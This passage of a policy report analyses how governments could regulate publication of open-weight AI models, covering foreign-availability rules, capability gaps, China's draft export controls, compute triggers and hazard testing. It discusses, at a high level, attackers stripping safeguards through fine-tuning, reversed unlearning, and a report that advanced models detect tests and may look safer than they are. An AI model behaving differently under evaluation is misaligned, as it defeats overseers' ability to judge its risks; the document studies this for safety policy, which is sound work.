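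An average score could badly mislead a regulator deciding whether two models are comparable. Suppose an open model scores 80 on tests of coding, mathematics and translation, but only 20 on a virology test. A second model scores 60 on each of the first three and 80 on virology. Both average 65. A regulator who looked only at the average would allow the second model's release because the first was already public, and would give everyone a much stronger virology assistant.

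The procedure for refused licences would also fit open release badly. The Secretary may not approve an export on foreign availability grounds if that approval would itself make the control ineffective. This stops exporters from defeating a control through a series of small shipments. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone unlimited access at once, so a developer's claim could succeed only if the control was already ineffective.

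### How one release raises the limit for everyone

Under section 768.10 of BIS's rules, once the Secretary removes a control because of foreign availability, similar but less sophisticated items lose their national security controls too. This makes sense for machines, since there is little point in restricting a slow computer when buyers can get a faster one.

Applied to open release, the same principle would let anyone publish a model no more capable than the best one already public. If C₁ is the capability of the best open model from one country, C₂ of the best from another, and so on, then:

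permitted level = the largest of C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ

If a control lapses once a comparable model is freely available, the most permissive country or the least careful developer sets the limit for everyone. Suppose the best open models from three countries score 50, 55 and 60, and a developer in the third country then publishes a model that scores 75. Developers in all three countries may now publish anything up to 75, even if two of the governments would have refused that release. A stolen model that someone posts online, or a release that officials approve by mistake, would have the same effect. The limit can't fall again, because people keep their copies.

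The definition of "comparable" can make the limit on open release rise faster. No two models perform identically, so regulators would have to allow some margin. Suppose they treat a model as comparable if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open one. Three releases in a row, each using the full margin, would raise the best open score by 9 points. On the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, about 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. Regulators could therefore permit a substantial advance without ever approving a model much better than the one before it. They could exclude models released under the margin from later comparisons, but they would then have to block some models barely better than what people could already download.

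Using each release to justify the next does little harm if each comparison covers the right abilities and the earlier release made them available. Blocking a model that scores 70 on a hazard test would deny attackers very little once a model that scores 75 is public. The danger is that an error in one comparison carries over into every later decision.

### How far open models are behind

The gap between open and closed models depends on what evaluators measure. From January to May 2026, the most capable open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In October, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months.

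The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested cyber abilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Public benchmarks can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed the frontier by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The figures may have changed with newer models, but the difference is a good reason for regulators to keep their own tests secret.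 A developer seeking permission to publish a model would also have an incentive to make existing open models look strong.

### What another comparable release can add

Two models with the same abilities on paper may differ in how much they help an attacker, partly because one may be more reliable. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and a failure at any step ruins it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the attack in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it will succeed in about 90% of attempts (0.99¹⁰). A test of only whether a model can do each step would show no difference between the two.

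Cost matters too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Governments could pay skilled people to do such work long before AI could, but many more attackers can afford $1,000. A later model that did the same work for $10 would add to the danger without adding a new ability.

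Safeguards affect whether a model is available for harmful use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of GLM-5.2 by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the risky tasks SaferAI set. A closed model with the same abilities is much less useful to an attacker if it usually refuses such requests and its developer can ban the account. Public access to an equally capable closed model therefore doesn't justify an open release on its own.

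Supporters of open release can reply that existing models become cheaper and easier to use without any new release, as users write better software around them and fine-tune them for particular jobs. If regulators treated every gain in convenience as a new danger, they would go on restricting models long after the underlying ability had spread. This is a good argument against blocking small improvements, but large ones still matter. A fair comparison would cover what an attacker could do with the existing open model after a reasonable amount of work, and how much that would cost.

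### The first dangerous release

A rule that exempts any model comparable to the best open one can't stop a foreign developer outside its reach from publishing the first open model that gives real help with making a biological weapon. If that happened, the rule would let domestic developers publish models with the same dangerous ability.

A rule based on foreign availability does little to help officials identify the first dangerous model developed at home. They can compare a proposed release with existing open models to see whether it would add new abilities, but most new abilities are harmless, so they still need a hazard-based test to decide what to stop. Foreign availability is more useful later, as a reason to lift a restriction that the hazard test once justified.

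Critics of controls stress what a country loses by keeping restrictions too long. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi won't wait for Washington to settle its access policies and will use the models available to them, which are increasingly Chinese. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June 2026 order to Anthropic and promoted it as a model any business could download and run on its own hardware.

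GLM-5.2 gave ordinary customers a quick substitute, but it was a weaker one for attackers, since AISI found that its cyber abilities were similar to those of closed models released months earlier. The order could therefore make Anthropic lose business immediately while still denying attackers capabilities they couldn't get from a downloadable model. Foreign availability may show that a control is losing sales before it shows that the control has stopped improving security.

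Lifting a ban also need not end a developer's other duties. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose release tiers based on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A developer could still be required to test a model and report the results even when a comparable one was already public. This would burden developers much less than a ban, and the tests could reveal that the two models were not comparable.

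### What regulators can do in a few months

If other countries don't cooperate, a control on open release can delay attackers only until a foreign developer publishes something comparable. Suppose a US company wants to publish a model that is weaker overall than Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A US ban would keep little general capability from anyone who could download Kimi K3. It would make sense only if the American model were better at something dangerous.

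Stopping a US company from publishing its best closed model would achieve more. It would delay attackers by about four months in general capability and six to seven months in cybersecurity, if the gaps Epoch measured in 2026 held. These estimates are rough because publishing the model would also show competitors how it worked and help them catch up.

A six-month gap is long enough for a 30-day evaluation and some further tests. The developer could also give security teams early access to the closed model, so they could look for flaws before attackers had a similar tool. But users would also need time to install the fixes, since Epoch's Firefox result shows that attackers can exploit a published fix before users install it. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. In biology, a few months would probably help less,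 because governments can't develop and stockpile treatments as quickly as a software company can issue an update.

The usual process of changing an international control list can take a year or more, far longer than the six-month gap. Even a part 768 claim could take most of those six months. A temporary restriction would suit this timescale better, especially if it expired on a fixed date unless officials showed that no comparable open model existed. They would have to measure the gap each time, since it has not shrunk steadily. Epoch's average gap for general capability rose from about three months in October 2025 to about four in early 2026.

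### The veto at Wassenaar

Governments can also respond to foreign availability by persuading supplier countries to adopt the same control. For dual-use items, they usually do this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, where every member has a veto. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the control lists, though members still agreed on incremental updates. A growing number of states and the EU adopted controls on the blocked items outside the Arrangement.

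France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and several other EU members had already put emerging technologies on national lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Those lists could differ in wording and coverage, which made compliance harder for companies exporting from more than one country. In November 2025 the EU added many of the blocked items to its common list as a new "500 series", which covers quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. This was the first time the EU had listed emerging technologies without agreement in one of the international regimes.

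This approach can work well for advanced chipmaking machines, because a few countries make nearly all of the best ones. If those countries agree on controls, buyers have few alternatives, and Russia's refusal hardly matters. A similar group could coordinate its rules on open models without waiting for Wassenaar. But China is not a member of Wassenaar, and its developers publish the strongest open models. An agreement among the US, the EU and their allies would not cover this main source of foreign availability.

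Just Security reported that Senator Josh Hawley proposed a different response, a ban on importing Chinese AI models. Such a ban might reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese models, but it would not keep those models from a foreign military or a criminal group abroad.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Its commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that generate and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign customers' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so it is much narrower in this respect than Lutnick's order to Anthropic.

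The draft would ban some exports and require licences for others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among the banned items the core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve national defence. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article about the draft, describes the conditions for restricting the core technology of other large models. Meeting any one of them is enough:

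- the developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights
- the model ranks among the ten most capable in the world

The first condition uses the same number as the US diffusion rule. Unlike a fixed threshold, the ranking condition adjusts as competitors release better models and older ones drop out of the top ten, so officials would never have to raise the limit by hand. But rank only compares a model with its rivals, so a model can drop out of the top ten and still be just as dangerous.

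Technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Rong explains that Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters but would not be restricted because its weights are public. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, would be exempt for the same reason. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the parameter limit, but the exemption would not cover it because it is closed.

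The status of a new open model is less clear. The ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that a developer might need permission to publish a restricted model for the first time. If the final rules work this way, Chinese officials will have a power over first publication that US officials generally don't have under the EAR. Exporters had to start registering certain technology transfers on the day of the announcement, before the public consultation closed on 15 November.

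According to a Jamestown Foundation analysis, China can't match US computing hardware, so it releases its models openly and lets developers around the world improve them, which offsets some of the effect of US chip controls. These controls may therefore encourage the open releases that make controls on American models less effective.

But Chinese officials also worry about what they might be giving away. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had convened Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and that the options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, Beijing may misjudge some models, and a dangerous model wrongly cleared for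 release would spread worldwide.

In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS after the October announcement, Vivek Chilukuri sees the draft as a sign that Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models may be shifting. The Straits Times commentary *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now. The exemption for published technology and the promise of simpler licences support this more cautious reading.

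If China started refusing some releases, the case for letting American controls lapse would weaken. A US restriction on a dangerous model would last longer because the most likely foreign substitute would not appear. US restrictions would help Chinese ones last in the same way, so each government has more reason to restrict a dangerous model if it expects the other to do the same. Both would still have to deal with developers in other countries. Lawfare reports that two days after the order to Anthropic, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen.

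In September 2026, the US and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. They could use the dialogue to compare hazard tests before either approved the release of a model that might be the first to fail such a test.

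## What would a release rule built from these tools do with different kinds of model?

A release rule could have three layers: a performance parameter, a list of named hazards and a substitute for the end-use catch-all. This version is the author's own illustration, and no government has proposed it.

Under the *compute trigger*, any developer that wants to publish the weights of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations or more must first let independent evaluators test the model. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the AI diffusion rule, which is reasonable because crossing it leads only to a test.

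The *capability list* decides whether the developer may publish. Nobody may publish the weights of a model that, with its safeguards removed, can do any of these things:

- give a person without specialist training decisive help in making a biological or chemical weapon
- design a pathogen that spreads more easily or causes worse disease than its natural relatives
- carry out a complete attack on a defended computer network without human help

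An ability counts only if it goes well beyond what people can already get from published models and other tools. The NTIA took this marginal-risk approach, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes it. The list covers models of every size, but only developers whose models exceed the compute trigger have to arrange tests before publishing them.

The *halt power* lets an official order a developer to postpone a release for 30 days. The official needs specific evidence of a danger as serious as those on the list, but the danger itself need not be listed. The order then lapses unless a judge extends it. An end-use catch-all can't work without a known recipient, so this power depends on evidence about the model instead.

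The table describes four hypothetical models and estimates their training compute with the usual formula of six operations per weight for each token of training data.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 1 billion | 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Biology model | 40 billion | 9 trillion DNA base pairs | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| General model with strong cyber skills | 1 trillion | 50 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁶ |
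| Small model distilled from a published one | 30 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²³ |

### What training compute reveals

Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and that data centre operators may be able to check a developer's figure. Evaluations come later and depend on what the evaluators think to look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues against using evaluations as the main trigger because they can't cover every risk a model might pose.

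Compute is also related to ability. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains, models make fewer errors as developers train them with more compute, and the improvement is fairly predictable. But this holds only if developers keep using the same methods, and their methods keep improving. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year, with estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold.

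Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. Developers could reach it with less than 10²⁵ operations, and so escape the trigger, in a little over two years at the slower rate or less than seven months at the faster rate.

Export control officials had to raise the old limits on computers as ordinary machines improved. With AI models, they would have to lower a compute trigger over time to keep catching the same abilities. Ordinary developers would meanwhile be using more compute every year, so the trigger would cover more and more harmless models. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that needed for common business and academic work, and found a large overlap. The compute for one academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. Limits strict enough to stop small-scale misuse would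 therefore disrupt a lot of legitimate work.

Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model. A user can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute at run time. All the threshold rules it examined apply to training compute, and none creates a duty based on run-time compute.

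*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a rough correction:

capability score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(run-time compute)

The constants a and b reflect how much each type of compute contributes. If they are equal, a model with a hundredth of the training compute gets the same score when it uses a hundred times as much compute at run time. The score could work for a closed model, because its developer controls how long it runs, but it works badly for open weights, because each user decides how much run-time compute to use and the regulator can't know the amount in advance.

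*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some researchers favour compute thresholds if governments design them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures. The California report takes the last position, which seems right for open release because the consequences of a mistake depend on what the threshold does. If compute decides who must take a test, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold loses some time and money, whereas if it decides who may publish, the rule keeps that model from everyone. Dangerous models below the threshold are a problem in both cases.

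### How well evaluators can measure danger

The capability list is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Testing an open-weight model as its developer built it isn't enough, because users can change it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. For a closer estimate, evaluators have to attack the model themselves, for example by fine-tuning it for harmful work.

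OpenAI took this approach before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers used malicious fine-tuning to look for the most dangerous version of the model that an attacker could make. To reach the company's "High" threshold for biology, a model must give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared their model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which anyone could already download. They didn't maliciously fine-tune those three, although an attacker could have, so the comparison probably erred on the side of caution by overstating what the new release added.

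*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology. Other leading open models did about as well, and the best models were within five points of the estimated score for human experts. A test with scores this close can hardly separate one model from another. The test also measures what a model knows, while the capability list concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. Evaluators would get better evidence by giving laboratory tasks to two groups of novices, one with the model and one without, but such trials are slow and expensive.

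Safeguards add little to the safety of open weights. Tse and colleagues report that attackers can undo safety training with a few harmful examples, and can get the model itself to write them. Some methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge mostly hide it, and researchers have reversed them by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. This makes the evaluators' job easier in one respect, because they can ignore how often the model refuses and measure only what it can do.

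The tests still need enough attempts. If a model can complete a network attack in 5% of tries, ten test runs have a 60% chance of showing no success (0.95¹⁰). With 60 runs, that chance falls below 5%. An attacker with a copy of the weights can keep trying for the cost of electricity and hardware, so a low success rate offers little protection. Tse and colleagues report that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which may make them look safer than they are.

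Failing the test is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than passing it. A model that completes the attack under realistic conditions clearly has the ability, but when a model doesn't complete it, the evaluators may have made too few attempts, used weak software around the model or fine-tuned it poorly.

### The translation model

The developer of the translation model could publish it without telling anyone. The model used about 0.03% of the compute that would trigger a test, it has none of the listed abilities, and officials would have no evidence to justify a halt order.

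A rule based only on generality would also allow the release. A rule based only on hazard would too, but someone would have to establish that the model was harmless. If every developer had to pay for biology and hacking tests, many small translation projects would never publish anything. The compute trigger is most useful here because it spares developers the cost of proving that an obviously harmless model is harmless.

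Someone might use the model to mass-produce scams in many languages, a small risk that no layer covers. That risk seems acceptable because people can already get this help elsewhere.

However, the model's purpose shouldn't affect the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, includes the principle that a declared purpose can't lower the tier a system's capabilities require. If the developer had fine-tuned the translator from a huge general model, it might still have all of that model's other skills.

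### The biology model

The biology model matches Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA from all domains of life, in size and amount of data. Evo 2's developers deliberately left viruses that infect human cells out of the training data. Suppose another laboratory includes them, along with new experimental data on how changes to a virus affect its behaviour.

The model used less than a quarter of the compute that would trigger a test, so the compute layer misses it. The capability list would forbid its publication if it could design more dangerous pathogens, but nobody has to check whether it can, and the laboratory may not know. An official could halt the release, but catching a serious danger this way would depend on the official happening to hear about the model from a worried colleague or a conference talk.

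A rule based only on generality would allow the biology model's release. Officials could lower the threshold to 2 × 10²⁴ operations, but this would also catch a general language model with 25 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, which can run on a good desktop computer. A hazard-based rule with compulsory tests would stop the biology model's release, but it would also require testing the translation model.

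A better repair is to add a second trigger based on training data. *ViroBench* (2026), which tested DNA and RNA models on tasks involving viruses, found that training data mattered more for classification than model size. Models trained on varied viral data consistently beat much larger ones trained without it. But the largest Evo 2 model matched or beat some specialised models, and a smaller model with no viral sequences in its training data also did well, perhaps because the genomes of other organisms contain old fragments of viruses. A data trigger would miss models like these.

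Leaving out the data isn't a complete safeguard either. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on some of the missing viral data. In some cases this quickly restored the model's ability to handle related viruses, at very little cost, but it worked much less well for more distant relatives. The model's predictions of the effects of mutations improved to about the level of a model trained on unfiltered data, though they still matched laboratory results only weakly. Filtering therefore did less than its designers might have hoped, but the abilities that came back were modest. Wei and colleagues note that filtering in language models has sometimes held up even after some malicious fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues count it among the most durable defences currently available.

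The rule would also have to cover the data and code. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, point out that a competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model from them. For the biology model, this would take 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips about 80 days at full speed, so withholding the weights would stop a lone attacker but only delay a government.

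### Sorting biological models and data by hazard

Two proposals from early 2026 offer tiers that a data trigger or the capability list could use. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels by what an AI model could learn from it. Level 0 covers the vast majority of data and has no restrictions. Controls become stricter at each level above it, from data that reveals general patterns in viruses to data on variants that spread more easily or cause worse disease than natural ones. At the top level, researchers might have to work inside a secure computing environment and leave the data there.

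The proposal restricts access to data before anyone trains a model. This could make open release easier, because publishing the weights is less worrying if attackers can't get the data they need to fine-tune the model for harm. But much viral data is already public, and Bloomfield and colleagues focus on new data. They also acknowledge that their levels assume a model's abilities closely follow the information in its training data. If models learn to generalise well from ordinary sequences, the levels will need revision.

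The main practical objection is that outbreaks require fast data sharing. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak. That helps once officials recognise the outbreak, but scientists may most need to compare data while they are still working out whether there is one. If the levels were used only to decide which models need a test, scientists could still share the data freely.

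Carter and Butchello sort models instead, into four risk levels:

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins interact | Everyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Designs gene therapy viruses that evade immunity | Such users with a reason to need it |
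| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens and new laboratory data | Such users with a specific project |

The hypothetical biology model would be at level 4. The rule is one level less strict for access through an interface that the developer monitors, so everyone could use a level 2 model that way.

This is much stricter than the illustrative rule. Only level 1 models could go to everyone, and broad models like Evo 2 would be at level 2 or above. Carter and Butchello argue that hosted access can reach more people, because many biologists lack the skills and computers to run a large model themselves. But hosting costs money every year, and laboratories with few resources or high staff turnover may struggle to check users. Several experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed also warned that checks on institutional affiliation tend to favour well-known universities over newer or poorer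 ones.

For models at level 2, the case for closing the weights seems weak unless tests show that fine-tuning can bring out a listed ability. The level 4 description is more useful to a regulator because a laboratory knows whether it has trained a model on data about dangerous pathogens and on new experimental results, and such training could be the data trigger.

### The general model

The general model used 30 times the compute that triggers a test, so its developer has to bring in evaluators. Suppose they remove its safeguards and run it 60 times against a defended test network, and it completes the whole attack 12 times, while the best published model never does. The capability list would then forbid publication, but the developer could still sell access through an interface it monitors.

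A second model, trained with the same compute, might find many flaws but complete none of the 60 attacks. Its developer may then publish it. A generality-based rule would either block both models or allow both. A hazard-based rule would separate them correctly, provided someone tested them. The two approaches work well together at this size because few developers can afford 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and officials can easily identify those that can.

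The list would still miss some danger. A skilled attacker could use the second model to find a flaw and do the rest by hand. Someone might also write better software around the model a month later, which could let it complete attacks it failed in the test. The list is deliberately worded to spare defenders' tools, because earlier descriptions of hacking software had covered them too. It would probably also allow a model like GLM-5.3, whose reported skill at turning public Firefox fixes into exploits falls short of a whole attack.

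GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, was more cautious than that. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, jointly wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues. According to the framework, selected security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model, may release a yellow one only in stages or to approved users, and must suspend the release of a red one. This gives developers more options than the illustrative rule, which only allows or forbids publication. Because developers of open models can't monitor users, Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for a given ability in an open model than in a closed one.

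The framework would also allow more risk where society is better prepared, for example with stronger network defences. That works for a product sold in one country, but published weights reach the best and worst defended countries at the same time. A regulator who considers only domestic defences will therefore underestimate the harm elsewhere.

The halt power would matter if new evidence appeared after the tests. Suppose the second model passes, and a week before its release a security company shows officials a cheap way to make it complete attacks. A 30-day order would give evaluators time to check the finding and defenders time to prepare. Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that a pause is worthwhile only if people use it to fix problems. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partners with early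 access to Mythos found more than 10,000 serious software flaws.

They consider a 30-day pause useful for software but too short for biology, where checking a model may take weeks or months. They would end a pause on a biology model when specified work is complete, such as an audit or an update to the screening of DNA orders. This is sensible, but a pause with no end date is easy to abuse. In the illustrative rule, a judge could extend an order for a biology model once officials had listed the remaining work and set a date for each part.

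Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a similar combination of tools. Its obligations would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Independent evaluators would then review the results.

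The financial conditions spare small companies, but they fit open release poorly. A model's danger to the public doesn't depend on its developer's income, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn very little. The framework also takes a model's active safeguards into account. That is fair for a closed model, but evaluators of an open one should assume that the safeguards will be removed.

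Anthropic offers several options for blocking dangerous models without giving officials too much power. One would make the agency go to court, and its temporary orders would expire unless a judge upheld them. The halt power follows this approach. Another would let the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of serious risk, and not on its own view of the danger. This would better protect developers from arbitrary orders, but officials could not respond to risks nobody had thought to test for, which are the main reason to have a catch-all.

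### Fine-tuned and distilled descendants

Suppose a model with 500 billion weights, trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, has passed its tests and is available to download. Someone fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens and publishes the result. The extra training takes 3 × 10²² operations, or about 0.07% of the original compute. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1%, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

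The last model in the table is a much smaller model distilled from the same parent, which means it was trained on text the parent generated. Training it took 3.6 × 10²³ operations, and generating the text took another 2 × 10²⁴. The total is well below the trigger.

Regulators have to decide whether to count the parent's compute. If they do, every hobbyist who adapts the model has to pay for a full evaluation, as does a hospital that adapts it to its own records. If they don't, the compute trigger misses both descendants. The diffusion rule exempted further training up to a limit, and the fine-tuning would have been far below it. A generality-based rule alone therefore restricts either almost all descendants or almost none. A hazard-based rule alone would forbid the dangerous ones, but officials would have to find them among a huge number of harmless uploads.

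The illustrative rule doesn't count the compute of a published parent, and relies instead on the parent's evaluators having already tried to make the most dangerous descendant they could. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* warns that an evaluation of a model does not transfer to its derivatives. That is plainly true when the evaluation tests the original model with its safeguards on. A worst-case test transfers better because it covers many of the changes users might make.

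Testing before release can't cover every modified version of a model. A user may have dangerous data that the evaluators lacked, or may combine the model with another one. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after any material change to the training data, training methods or tools. A company will probably do this if the law requires it, but an anonymous uploader won't. Attackers don't all need the skill to modify a model, because one capable team can remove its safeguards and post the result for everyone else. The capability list would at least let officials order large hosting websites to delete a dangerous modified version.

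Distillation from a closed model is more worrying. The closed model may have abilities on the control list that its developer keeps behind safeguards, and nobody has tested whether its weights would be safe to publish. A small model trained on its answers could inherit some of those abilities and still fall far below the compute trigger. Regulators could count the closed model's compute toward the small model's total, but they would often have to rely on the small model's developer to disclose where the training text came from.

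### Objections from supporters of open models

Many companies oppose restrictions on open weights. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also signed by Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

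The illustrative rule meets some of these objections. It exempts small models, permits distillation, and blocks a large model only when tests have shown a listed ability. However, it doesn't wait for actual harm. Waiting would be reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but by the time someone has used an open model in an attack, the weights have spread too widely to recall.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded to the letter in July 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that it supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that broad access always helps defenders more than attackers, because a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while preparing a defence would take years. He wanted to settle such questions by testing models before release.

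Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells closed models and has not released an open one. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. In the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Masnick charges more bluntly that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

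The criticism has some force even against a rule whose wording treats all developers alike. Suppose an open and a closed model have identical abilities, including one on the capability list. The closed model can still be sold with safeguards and monitoring, but the open one can't be published because evaluators must assume that users will remove its safeguards. This difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk, but it still gives closed developers a commercial advantage. Limiting the list to a few severe dangers, paying for the tests with public money, and making evaluators finish by a fixed date would each keep that advantage small.

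Developers can also make open models that are more likely to pass. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the US should make safer open models a national priority. For a language model, the most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A developer that does this could ask evaluators to check early versions of the model and learn of any problem before paying for the full training run.
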